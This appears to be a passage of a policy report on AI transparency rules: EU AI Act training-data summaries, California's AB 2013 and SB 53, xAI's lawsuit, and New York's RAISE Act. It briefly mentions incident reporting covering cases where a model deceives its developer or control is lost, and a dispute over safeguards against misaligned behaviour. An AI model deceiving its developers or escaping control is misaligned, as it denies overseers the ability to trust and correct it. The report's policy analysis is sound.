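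These requests are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. A request is not a finding that a company has broken the law. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was still reviewing replies and had not named the companies. Some of the companies were Chinese, and the requests may have prompted some of the summaries that Chinese developers published after August, but outsiders cannot check this while the recipients remain secret.

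OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already published summaries, so they were probably not among the 30. For them, the main question is whether a vague summary is enough. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it doesn't check whether the company used a particular book or article. Listing categories of websites instead of their names doesn't seem to satisfy the template, but the Commission has not announced a decision on this.

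The office has opened several channels for complaints, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider. The general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so a photographer who finds no useful information in a summary can't use the tool to complain, even though the EU created the summary largely for rights holders.

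### California's training-data law

AB 2013 requires some disclosures that the EU template doesn't. Developers have to say whether their datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and when they first used it. They also have to describe the sources or owners of the datasets, but only in a "high-level summary", and may give the amount of data as a range.

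The Californian law also gives developers no extra time for older models. It covers systems released since January 2022, so developers had to describe the training data for models such as GPT-4 and Llama 4 by January 2026 if Californians could still use them. But the law sets no penalty and assigns no agency to check the statements. To enforce it, the state's attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

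OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that posted statements. Both described their sources mainly in broad categories, much as they do in their system cards, and neither gave a full list. The law made them address copyright and personal information directly, which they can avoid doing in a system card. But an author learns almost nothing from a statement that a huge collection of web pages includes copyrighted work, because nearly everything people write online is under copyright.

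xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them were trade secrets, and that forcing it to reveal them would amount to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compelled it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He was not persuaded that xAI had identified specific trade secrets that the law would make it reveal. The decision did not settle the case, but it shows how hard it is to argue that a law requires too much disclosure when it requires only a high-level summary. xAI has since published a summary for Grok 4.5 under the EU's template. This doesn't prove its claim was baseless, because companies can also keep a lot of detail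 private under that template.

### Safety documents under SB 53

SB 53 mostly turned what the leading developers already did into a legal duty. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. When they release a new frontier model, they also have to publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part in it. They may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they have to describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

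Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and links to it from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. This framework can differ from the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the voluntary policy in February 2026, but it still has to address them in the legal framework because SB 53 counts help with making such weapons as a catastrophic risk.

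Under SB 53, publishing a model's report late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, could also bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither company publishes its training compute, so outsiders can't be sure which of their models the law covers.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" hacking ability, and the framework required protection against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could make the accusation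 because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's system card. A more precise framework would make the dispute easier to resolve.

The public learns much less about incidents. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The reports are confidential, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. Catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer count, but stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone is injured or killed. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

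New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. These reports will help officials respond faster, but they won't replace public accounts such as the one OpenAI published in August.

### Vague answers and trade secrets

Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that disclosure rules for AI data often miss their aims because lawmakers pay too little attention to how people use the information. They compare these rules with nutrition labels on food. Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the transparency index, so they are unlikely to oppose disclosure in general.

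The EU summaries support their argument. A template can prevent some vagueness by asking for particular facts. OpenAI and Anthropic named their crawlers when the EU asked for the names, but when it asked for general descriptions, they wrote sentences that could apply to almost any model. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for adopting much of the organisation's proposed structure but replacing exact figures with broad ranges. The companies also replaced the list of websites with categories, so asking for specific facts is not enough without enforcement.

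The Commission chose the ranges partly to protect trade secrets. It also decided not to require the exact mix of sources, which is probably what a competitor would most like to know. Warso and Keller of Open Future think even a complete summary would reveal nothing valuable, because all the major developers train on roughly the same public material. If they are right, the developers' lists of top websites would be almost identical. They offer no data to support their claim, and companies may filter the same pages very differently, which would affect how much text they use from each site.

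Companies can report a model's training compute to the AI Office confidentially, so the office can decide whether the stricter safety rules apply without revealing the figure to rivals. Confidential reporting is much less useful for copyright, because an author can't act on a list of training data that only the regulator has seen.

The European Commission recommends that a developer tell rights holders, on request, whether it scraped a website missing from its public list and used the site's protected content for training. This would let a newspaper find out whether its own site was used without revealing the full list to competitors. However, developers can refuse to answer because the recommendation is voluntary.
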